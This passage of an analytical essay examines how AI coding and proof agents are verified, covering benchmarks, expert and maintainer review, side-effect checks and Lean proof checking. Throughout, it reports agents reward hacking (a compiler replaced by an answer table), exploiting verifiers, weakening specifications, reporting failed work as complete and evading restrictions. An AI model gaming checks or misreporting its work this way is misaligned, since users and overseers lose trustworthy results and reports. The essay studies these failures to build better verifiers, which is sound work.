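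Larger programs also had far fewer visible tests relative to their size, which probably explains part of the trend. The last column below shows the average number of visible tests divided by the average size of the reference program.

| Size of program | Tasks | Average lines of code | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
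| 10,000–25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

### How much of the gap is gaming?

Checks clearly miss some of what users mean. One agent was supposed to write a compiler, which translates a program into instructions a computer can run. Instead it wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up the answers to the visible tests in a table.

But Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, and honest mistakes can produce a large gap. Suppose each feature works correctly in 95% of situations and the errors are independent. A test that combines three features will then pass about 86% of the time, and one that combines ten will pass about 60%. If the agent has repaired every failure it could see, its visible score will be 100%, so the gaps will be about 14 and 40 points without any cheating.

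Less capable models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were programming errors. This pattern doesn't rule out gaming, since models also cheat more on tasks they find hard. Giving the agents more attempts to improve their code didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings widened it. This could be because agents find new tricks, or because they keep repairing single features without fixing how they work together.

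Someone would have to read the programs to tell the causes apart. When Gabor and colleagues did this for their contest problems, they found that of the submissions that failed only the hidden tests, just half were reward hacks. The proportion may differ for programs thousands of times longer, but it shows that a failed hidden test is weak evidence of cheating.

The user has a broken database either way. The cause matters to the developer because a monitor like the Qwen team's may catch an agent looking up answers, but an honest mistake leaves nothing suspicious in the log. To catch the mistake, the developer needs tests that combine features. Thirty features form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Testing fresh random combinations would still give a fair estimate of how often the program fails, and an agent couldn't pass by memorising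 earlier tests.

### Judging a web page by using it

A user who asks for a web page cares about how it looks and what happens when they click on it. The Qwen team first had judge models score pages on a rubric covering function, appearance, layout and ease of use. When a judge read only the source code, a model could raise its score by padding the code.

The team then built an interactive judge, which opens the page in a browser and tries it out as a user might. Extra code that doesn't change how the page behaves shouldn't raise its score, and the team report that the judge resisted this padding. Its test is also closer to what the user wanted, since a button that looks right in the code may do nothing when pressed.

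An interactive judge can still miss a fault if it never tries the relevant action. For example, a booking form might work until a visitor goes back a page and loses everything they typed. A judge that fills in the form once and submits it would pass the page. The judge is also only imitating a user, so unless somebody tells it, it can't know that the customers of the person who requested the page are mostly elderly and need larger text.

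### Learning from users' reactions

Another option is to learn from the people who made the requests. The Qwen team call users the most faithful verifiers and train models on what users say and do after an agent responds, such as thanking it, correcting it or asking it to start again. Of the 535,737 annotated rounds of interaction in their data, 3.5% were positive.

That is about 19,000 positive rounds, enough to be useful, but because they are rare, even a low rate of labelling mistakes can make many of the positive labels wrong. Suppose 35 rounds in every 1,000 are truly positive and a labeller mistakes 2% of the others for praise. That adds 19 false positives, so about a third of the positive labels would be wrong. A lack of praise is also hard to interpret, because a satisfied user may move on to the next task without comment.

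Training on this feedback improved results on five of the team's internal coding benchmarks, including a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one. This suggests users' reactions contain information that ordinary tests miss. But the benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't easily tell how well they reflect what users wanted.

User approval is itself a proxy. Anna might have thanked the agent for its clear and correct answer and discovered the missing deadline only after her sale fell through. Users can judge whether a page looks right, but many can't judge whether its code is secure. They also react to things other than quality, such as a confident tone.

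Training on approval can make this worse. Suppose 30 of an agent's 100 pieces of work have a serious fault, and users notice and reject ten of them. They approve the other 90, of which 20 (22%) are faulty. If the agent learns to write more reassuring summaries and users notice only three faults, they approve 97 pieces, of which 27 (28%) are faulty. Approval has risen by seven points, although the work hasn't improved.

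Later feedback would help, such as whether the user kept the code, had to repair it, or came back with a complaint. It is slower to collect and harder to link to a particular decision the agent made, but it could reveal faults that nobody thought to check for, which a fixed rubric can't do.

### Expert grading at Epoch AI

In October 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Experts graded the work by the standards they apply to employees. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted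 it.

Many of the faults were failures of judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, when its own setup had caused them. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Both the report and the chart would pass a checklist that required a main finding in the report and the right data in the chart.

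In November, Epoch tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The two were roughly level on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models in this round met the standard for employees either.

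The gap doesn't necessarily mean that Fable 5.2 is better at working out what people want. Models with similar totals can have different strengths. Lee found this with the previous versions in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the whole index but three points behind on software engineering. The number of tasks is also small. If the November test had about as many as October's, large differences on two or three of them could account for the whole gap.

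Tasks from other experts can also produce a different ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. A model that suits a law firm may not suit a research organisation, so users may have to test models on their own work to find out which is better for it.

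Epoch's experience also shows that models can learn to meet a standard that depends partly on taste. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

Expert grading works well here because the graders know what they want and can recognise a fault that no rubric predicted. But the Qwen team point out that it is too expensive for training, which can require many thousands of judgements. Model graders would be cheaper, but when Epoch had the models compare their own output with better human work, they picked their own.

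## Can maintainability and side effects be checked?

Maintainability is how easily people or other agents can understand and change software later. Poor maintainability is harder for an expert to spot than an overcrowded chart, because badly organised code can work perfectly for months until somebody needs to change it. Side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes, are also easy to overlook because they can turn up anywhere the agent was able to act.

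### Building on the agent's own code

One way to test maintainability is to have an agent write a program and then keep asking it to add features. If the first version was badly designed, the later ones should be harder to write. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) does this with 36 problems of 3 to 8 stages each, for 196 stages in total.

In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scattered Python-specific rules through its first version has to rewrite much of it, while one that kept them separate can add a language fairly easily. The agent never sees the tests or the requirements for later stages. It also starts each stage with no memory of the previous conversation, so it has to work from the existing code.

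To solve a stage, the program must pass the new tests and those from every earlier stage. The best model in the paper, GPT-5.5, solved 29 stages (14.8%), and no model completed a whole problem. The newer GPT-6 Astra leads Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard with 16.3%, only three more stages. Astra passed all the new tests in 31.6% of stages, but in nearly half of those it failed a test from an earlier stage.

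Orlanski and colleagues also measure the code itself. They call the first measure erosion, and it shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function *f* has a mass of

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

where *CC* is the number of independent paths through the function and *SLOC* is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than 10 paths. Suppose a program has three functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, and one with 20 paths and 100 lines. The small functions have a mass of 20 each and the large one has a mass of 200, so erosion is 200/260, or 77%. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns.

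Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding command-line options to the program's main function by hand, and the function grew from 38 lines to 240. Agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 Python projects on GitHub. The comparison is rough because the agents were building small programs from scratch, while many of the GitHub projects were mature.

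### Tidier code that was no easier to extend

If these measures capture maintainability, reducing erosion early should help an agent in later stages. Orlanski and colleagues tested an instruction that listed common kinds of bloat and told the agent to avoid them.

| Model | Erosion, normal instructions | Erosion, told to avoid bloat | Stages solved, normal | Stages solved, told to avoid bloat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
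| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The code became much tidier, but no model solved more stages. The instruction may have drawn effort away from getting the program right, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict. Or erosion may have little effect on how hard a program is to extend when there are so few stages. The tidier code might still have been easier for a person to read, which the experiment didn't test.

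Developers should be careful about rewarding low erosion in training, because an agent could bring the score to zero by splitting every long function into pieces with 10 paths or fewer, even if the pieces made sense only when read together.

### Multi-step SWE

SlopCodeBench's stages are fairly small. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) presents a harder test with 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps. Each step is a substantial request with a time limit of two to four hours. In one task, an agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it one version at a time to 5.5.

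The researchers attacked their own verifiers during development and added a new check after each successful attack. In one early version, a background process left running by the agent could overwrite the file containing the score. In another, a program appeared to make an encryption function 194 times faster by storing its answers to repeated inputs, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifiers now keep the score where the agent can't access it and change the inputs on every timed run. An unknown exploit could still work, but the known ones shouldn't inflate the results.

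Nine models attempted each task four times. These are the results for the top five:

| Model | Steps passed | Attempts that solved the whole task | Tasks solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.8% | 18.5% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.1% | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.1% | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.7% | 10.1% | 21.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.7% | 6.9% | 15.9% |

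Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not solved by any model. But any long chain of uncertain steps produces a gap between steps passed and tasks solved, so the gap isn't evidence of poor maintainability. If Opus 5.5 had passed each step independently with a probability of 56.8%, it would have completed an eight-step task about 1% of the time. It did far better, probably because some tasks were easy for it at every step.

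The models passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Bad early code would explain this, but so would differences in task difficulty. Most of the verifiers also retest earlier features, so one unfixed bug can make every later step fail.

To measure the effect of the agent's own code, researchers would also have to give agents the same step starting from a good reference solution. Suppose a model passes step six 50% of the time from the reference code and 30% from its own. The 20-point difference would be due to the code it wrote earlier. Zeng, Liu and Lin leave this comparison to future work. SlopCodeBench doesn't provide it either, because even its "isolated" score, which ignores the earlier tests, comes from running the agent's own code.

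The comparison would still mix two problems, since the agent's earlier code may be buggy as well as badly organised. Including only attempts that had passed every previous step would exclude most of the bugs and so measure the design better.

### When the agent says it has finished

In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

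These reports are weak evidence of whether the work is good. When an agent reported a step as finished with no shortcomings, the step had failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, with corresponding failure rates of 26% and 43%, but a developer who trusted them would still accept a lot of broken work.

Agents often stopped because their own tests passed. If an agent misunderstands the specification, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding and miss the resulting errors. Successful agents more often compared their program with something independent, such as an official test suite or another program that already worked.

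All of these tests measure how well an agent can extend its own code, which may differ from how well a person could. A stronger agent might easily extend a program that no human could follow. Code that people can't maintain would then pass tests like these, which matters if people are supposed to take over when the agent fails.

### Would maintainers accept the work?

A project's maintainers can form an opinion of its code before the next feature request arrives. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written changes to their software. The changes came from tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously merged. They weren't told who had written each change.

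The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR expressed each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of that figure. A model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Across five models, the test score was on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' score.

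Their reasons ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the reported bug. The result probably understates what the agents could contribute because, unlike human developers, they had no chance to revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures don't describe the models of late 2026. In an earlier study, METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, so METR doesn't consider the two studies strictly comparable.

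The 68% figure is also a reason for caution about human review. If all the merged changes were good enough, these maintainers wrongly rejected almost a third of them. Some of those rejections are a matter of taste, since the maintainers judged about 85% of the human changes to be at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

### Writing the maintainers' standards down

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' judgement into a reusable test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks for which open-source maintainers wrote criteria for a change they would merge. A change that fails any criterion classed as a blocker scores zero. Where possible, programs do the checking, such as testing whether an agent's new tests fail on the original, broken code. A judge model assesses qualities such as readability.

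One task asks for a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for only the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly to the function's current output destination. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the output could detect the difference. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. A maintainer had foreseen this problem and made it a blocker.

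Criteria like this can catch a maintainability problem before anyone makes the later change, but only if the maintainer thought of it. The newer version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. The drop could come from harder tasks as well as stricter marking. On Senior SWE-bench, another test that counts taste as well as correctness, the best models solve 34.7% of tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*.

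Cognition's reviewers also found faults in human work. For 80% of version 2.0's tasks, they used a reference solution different from the one the project had merged, and an automated audit found a security flaw in one merged solution. So a maintainer's approval is useful evidence of quality but doesn't guarantee it.

### Twice the output and no more reverts

One company's records show no sudden trouble from AI-written code, although the benchmark results suggest that companies relying on it should run into trouble. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes each engineer merged. By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI had written about 90% of the changes by then.

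The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, though it should have risen if much of that code were seriously faulty. The company still merged 85% of proposed changes, down from 91%. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who took over code written with AI help had no more trouble extending it than those who took over code written without it.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts are a poor measure of maintainability. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. A function that has become hard to follow gives nobody a reason to revert a change.

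The share of changes that are reverted can also stay level while the number of faults grows. If a company goes from 1,000 changes with 20 reverts to 2,000 changes with 40, the share stays at 2%, but the company has twice as many faults to deal with. He and colleagues estimate that, by April 2026, AI use had raised the number of changes per developer by a factor of 1.8 and the number of reverts by a factor of 1.4. Bug fixes had risen by a factor of 2.6, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they repaired old bugs or new ones. However, developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a new feature in the 14 days after an AI-written change.

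The company's own checks also changed during the study. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. With fewer people reading the code, the company may have found fewer faults.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a survey of open-source AI projects, also found less human review of AI-written changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may depend on who uses AI most.

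The study is also limited by how new the code is. AI's share of the company's code rose fastest after November 2025, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the study ended. AI adoption raised output by about 44% in code collections created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. If AI-written code ages badly, the gains in the newer collections should shrink over the next few years, and researchers could use the same records to check.

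### Checking that nothing else changed

A verifier can confirm that an agent made the change a user wanted by checking the one place where that change should appear, but it has to check everything else to confirm that the agent did no damage.

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct one customer's name in a database of 10,000 records. In symbols, let *x<sub>i</sub>* be record *i* before the work and *x<sub>i</sub>*′ the same record afterwards, and let *w* be the record to correct. The two checks are

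$$x_w' = \text{the correct name} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_i' = x_i \ \text{ for every } i \neq w$$

In a database of 10,000 records, checking that the agent changed the right record correctly takes one lookup, but checking that it left the others alone takes 9,999. If the agent damaged one other record, checking 100 of them at random would find the damage only about 1% of the time. A full comparison would find it, but would miss changes to files, settings or other systems outside the database, which the agent may also have been able to make.

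In one way, side effects are easier to check than quality. Nobody has to decide what each of the 9,999 records should contain, because each should match the old version.

But some extra changes are acceptable. Correcting the name should probably also update a search index and the date of the last edit. A verifier that allowed only the name to change would reject correct work, so somebody has to list the acceptable side effects. That list depends partly on what the user would want, which may be as hard to write down as the rest of their request.

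### Comparing before and after

Software developers already make this comparison with regression tests, and several recent benchmarks use them to measure unintended changes by agents. SWE-Chain (Zeng, Liu and Lin) takes agents through 155 upgrades of Python packages and counts the tests that passed before an upgrade and failed after it. In Multi-step SWE's migration tasks, the verifier replays recorded requests to the original program and compares the responses.

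This caught a side effect in a task to modernise an old Java program. GPT-6 Astra upgraded a component called Guice without being asked, and it failed the step because the upgrade changed how the program handled two web requests. In another attempt, an agent made the same upgrade but compared the program with the original, noticed the difference and reversed it.

Regression tests check only a sample of what a program does. Most of the changes in METR's study had passed such tests, yet the maintainers rejected some of those for breaking other code. If a change affects the output for one input in 10,000, comparing the old and new versions on 1,000 random inputs will miss it about 90% of the time.

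These benchmarks also mainly check the program. If an agent deleted a user's backups or sent an unwanted email while fixing a bug, it would normally lose no points. Froger and colleagues' verifier for GAIA2 checks every change an agent makes on a simulated smartphone, but a real phone or company network has no complete record of changes. Even a perfect comparison of the system before and after the task would miss an agent that read private data, because reading doesn't change anything.

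### Limiting what the agent can do

Developers can prevent some side effects by restricting permissions. An agent that can't open the backup folder can't delete the backups, even if no one checks. In 56 of Multi-step SWE's 69 tasks, the agent can reach only the AI model itself over the network.

Restrictions don't prevent damage an agent can do within its permissions. An agent fixing the SymPy function has to be able to edit it, and a bad edit can break every program that calls it. Tight restrictions also hinder legitimate work, and an agent may get around them, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

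FrontierCode has a milder version that examines the finished work. Its scope criteria can limit which files a change touches, how many lines it adds, or what kind of edit is acceptable in a particular function. To set these limits, the maintainer has to know roughly what a good solution looks like, so each set fits only one task.

### Penalising impact

A more general idea is to subtract points for everything the agent changes, without listing what it must leave alone. The score becomes

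$$\text{score} = R - \lambda\, d(s, s_0)$$

where *R* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state the agent leaves behind, *s*<sub>0</sub> is the state for comparison, *d* measures the difference between them, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The effect of the penalty depends on what *d* measures. Suppose *d* counts changed lines, and an agent can either fix a bug properly by changing 40 lines of shared code or add a 5-line workaround that passes the same tests. With a reward of 10 and λ at 0.1, the proper fix scores 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 6, while the workaround scores 9.5. A smaller λ narrows the gap, but the workaround still scores higher. If λ is above 0.25, doing nothing scores better than the proper fix.

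A penalty on side effects can make code less maintainable. FrontierCode 2.0 has criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug wherever it occurs, and an agent that changes as little as possible would fail them. Counting changed lines or files also ignores how serious each change is. Deleting the only copy of someone's thesis counts as one changed file, the same as renaming a scratch document.

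The penalty could instead apply only to changes that are hard to undo. Deleting the thesis would then carry a large penalty, or almost none if there was a backup. This is closer to what people care about, but it would miss harm done before anyone reverses the change, such as a shop showing the wrong prices for an hour.

Choosing the comparison state, *s*<sub>0</sub>, is also difficult. If *s*<sub>0</sub> is the state before the agent started, the agent loses points for changes its colleagues made in the meantime, and could gain points by undoing their work. If *s*<sub>0</sub> is the state that would have resulted without the agent, someone has to predict that state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can avoid this choice in their result about holding everything else constant only because their model lists every attribute that matters.

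### The price of waiting

The checks on maintainability take far more time and labour than an ordinary test suite. One run of Multi-step SWE would take 1,298 hours if an agent used the full time limit on every step. FrontierCode's first 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of maintainers' time, at 40 hours or more per task. That is practical for a benchmark that developers use to compare finished models. The checks are harder to use in training, because training has to wait for each attempt's score.

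Suppose a developer wants to reward good design in the first step of an eight-step task, using GRPO with eight attempts. If each step takes two hours, scoring the first step alone takes 16 agent-hours, while carrying every attempt through to the last step takes 128 agent-hours. It is also hard to tell from the final score whether an early design decision caused a failure or the agent made a mistake in step seven.

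A developer could save time by training a judge model to predict from the first version of a program how the later steps will go. That judge would be another proxy, with errors that an agent could learn to exploit. Running the full sequence would then be most useful as an occasional audit on tasks not used in training.

Checking for side effects is usually much quicker than checking maintainability. Replaying a program's recorded behaviour can take only minutes and needs little human judgement, so developers can do it after every training attempt. These checks have made it much harder for an agent to break a known feature unnoticed. They do much less to protect anything nobody recorded, and backups and narrow permissions are probably a better use of effort there than another verifier.

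## What happens where correctness can be fully specified?

Regression tests and audits usually examine a sample, so they can miss a rare fault, whereas a proof covers every case. If people can state exactly what correct work is, an AI system can supply a proof that its work fits that description, and a computer can check the proof. The optimistic view is most likely to hold for work of this kind.

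### How a proof checker works

Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people leave the checking to software such as Lean. An author writes a statement and its proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

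The AI model that found the proof can be unreliable, because the kernel should reject any step it gets wrong. Confident wording, which fooled some of the verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested, has no effect. A false statement has no valid proof, so a model can't produce one by trying harder. To fake a result, it would have to exploit one of the things people still have to trust:

- the kernel, which might have a bug
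- the axioms, which are the assumptions a proof may use without proving them
- the formal statement, which might not mean what its readers think

Axioms are the easiest of these to check. Lean has three standard ones, and a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list also shows whether the author left a step unproved, because Lean treats the placeholder for a missing step as an extra axiom.

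The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks when a proof's author may be trying to mislead, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. In the strictest check, a person writes the statement to be proved in a separate file, and a program called Comparator checks that the proof is valid and proves exactly that statement.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

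The same ideas apply to software, where the statement is a specification of what a program must do. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a program that looks for a number *x* in a list of *n* numbers, *a*<sub>0</sub> to *a*<sub>*n*−1</sub>. It returns a position *i*, or *n* if the number isn't there. The specification has three conditions:

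$$0 \le i \le n \qquad\quad i < n \Rightarrow a_i = x \qquad\quad a_k \ne x \ \text{ for every } k < i$$

If somebody forgets the third condition, a program that ignores the list and always returns *n* meets the specification. The first condition holds, and the second applies only when *i* is less than *n*. A computer could verify a proof of this, even though the program never finds anything. With the third condition restored, the program fails on every list that contains *x*.

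A specification can also require too much. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is 3 or more. A version that leaves out "positive" looks right but is false, because all three numbers could be zero.

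A mistake that makes a formal statement impossible to prove tends to come to light when attempts to prove it fail. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the intended one, so a successful proof doesn't reveal the mistake. A model rewarded for proofs would also gain from weakening a statement and lose from strengthening it.

Reading the statement is therefore essential, and it can be a lot of work. In November 2026, anyone checking a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous result in algebra, had to read about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is the proof produced by the company Axiom's system. This is reasonable for some errors, since a wrong definition of one group would probably leave a real group off the list and make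 the theorem false. But a proof wouldn't reveal a definition so loose that it included every group.

Sometimes the formal statement isn't the paper's main result. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did.

### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), traced the error to a missing check in the kernel. Another user reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, true or false. The developers had a fix one hour after receiving the report.

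The false disproof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker in a different programming language, by exploiting a second, unrelated bug. Nanoda's current version no longer had that bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the kernel's design. Independent checkers can thus share faults, as Knight and Leveson's programs did, though the checkers' faults seem to be much rarer.

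Lawrence Paulson, who writes about proof software, doubted that second checkers were worth the trouble. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he said he knew of no case where one had caught an error that the kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more kernel bugs, and that nanoda caught all of them.

In October, Lean's developers went beyond patching and released con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) explains that con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless the set theory used in that proof contains one. This guarantee rules out every programming mistake in the checker's design that could let a false proof through, including mistakes no attacker has found, whereas the hacker-fixer loops could only patch exploits that their hackers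 discovered.

Con-leche still depends on the software that compiles and runs it, so the developers wrote a second version, con-ron, in Rust and proved that it follows the same method. A false proof would probably pass both versions only if two unrelated compilers had separate bugs.

AI systems have proved very good at finding bugs in proof checkers when people ask them to. But Joachim Breitner, who led the work on con-leche, wrote in December that he hadn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked (Breitner (2026), *Riemann con leche*).

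### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The biggest test of these methods came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no readable paper.

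The statement was short, however. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, says in effect that

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s \ne 1,\quad s \notin \{-2,-4,-6,\ldots\} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described this formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody wrote the statement to suit the proof.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and proof were correct. Their certification followed four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier. The main checks, including some by individual mathematicians, each excluded a different fault:

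| Possible fault | How people excluded it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version |
| The code proves a different statement with the same name | Two tools compared the theorem with a separate file based only on Mathlib |
| The proof assumes something it should prove | A list of its axioms contained only the three standard ones |
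| Lean's kernel has a bug | Independent checkers in several programming languages accepted the proof |
| Lean's logic has a flaw | Con-leche and con-ron, which come with proofs based on set theory, accepted it |
| The files contain malicious code | The checkers read an exported copy that couldn't run any code |

Dozens of people also compiled the files successfully, but that alone would have been weaker evidence. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) had shown that a bug outside the kernel could make Lean display a nonsensical proof as correct. The bug affected version 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's files (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Running other checkers on the exported proof avoided relying on Lean's display.

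Some checkers initially failed to accept good work. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict on the proof because it used a feature they didn't support. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. These failures did little harm because the programs reported exactly why they had stopped.

The checking was also faster than reading 17 million lines. Con-leche took just over three minutes on a large computer, and nanoda took 28 minutes.

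On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*), who had already checked the original, found that the new version proved identical statements, and six checkers accepted it. According to Jay (2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*), an ordinary computer can build it in one to two hours, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine.

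As the optimistic view predicts, these layers leave no realistic way for the proof to be wrong, and another checker would add very little confidence. But the checkers gave the same result for both versions, although one was more than 200 times as long as the other. They did not assess length or clarity, which improved only because people cared about them.

Mathematicians still have to work out why the proof succeeds. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but the argument in its November draft rests on 13 hypotheses that the guide doesn't prove. A readable account can also differ from the formal proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so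 checking the Lean proof doesn't establish that the written proof is right.

### Training agents to write proven code

In October 2026, Ma and colleagues reported on training a model against a program verifier, which tries to prove that code meets its specification for every possible input. The model received a specification and had to write the code and the hints that the verifier needs to complete a proof. It could run the verifier repeatedly and revise its work, whereas the Riemann checks took place after the work was finished.

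They used two benchmarks. DafnyBench consists mostly of textbook algorithms and small libraries. SWE-Proof is based on the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the task is to write a small Python program that captures the behaviour each fix requires.

A verifier checks only what it is given, so a model can pass by changing what gets checked. It might delete a condition from the specification, as in the search example, or limit the program to easy inputs. It might also insert an instruction to assume what it was supposed to prove. The researchers therefore ran an integrity audit on every submission, and the audit could overrule the verifier's result.

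| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Complete proof of a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5, as an episode penalty |
| Proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

Partial credit depends on how many of the required facts the verifier can prove. The researchers set the list of facts before each attempt so the model couldn't earn points by choosing easier ones.

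This scoring also gives the model a reasonable alternative to cheating when it can't finish, because an honest partial attempt never scores below a dishonest one. That wasn't so in OpenAI's July 2026 tests, where agents kept looking for ways to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve.

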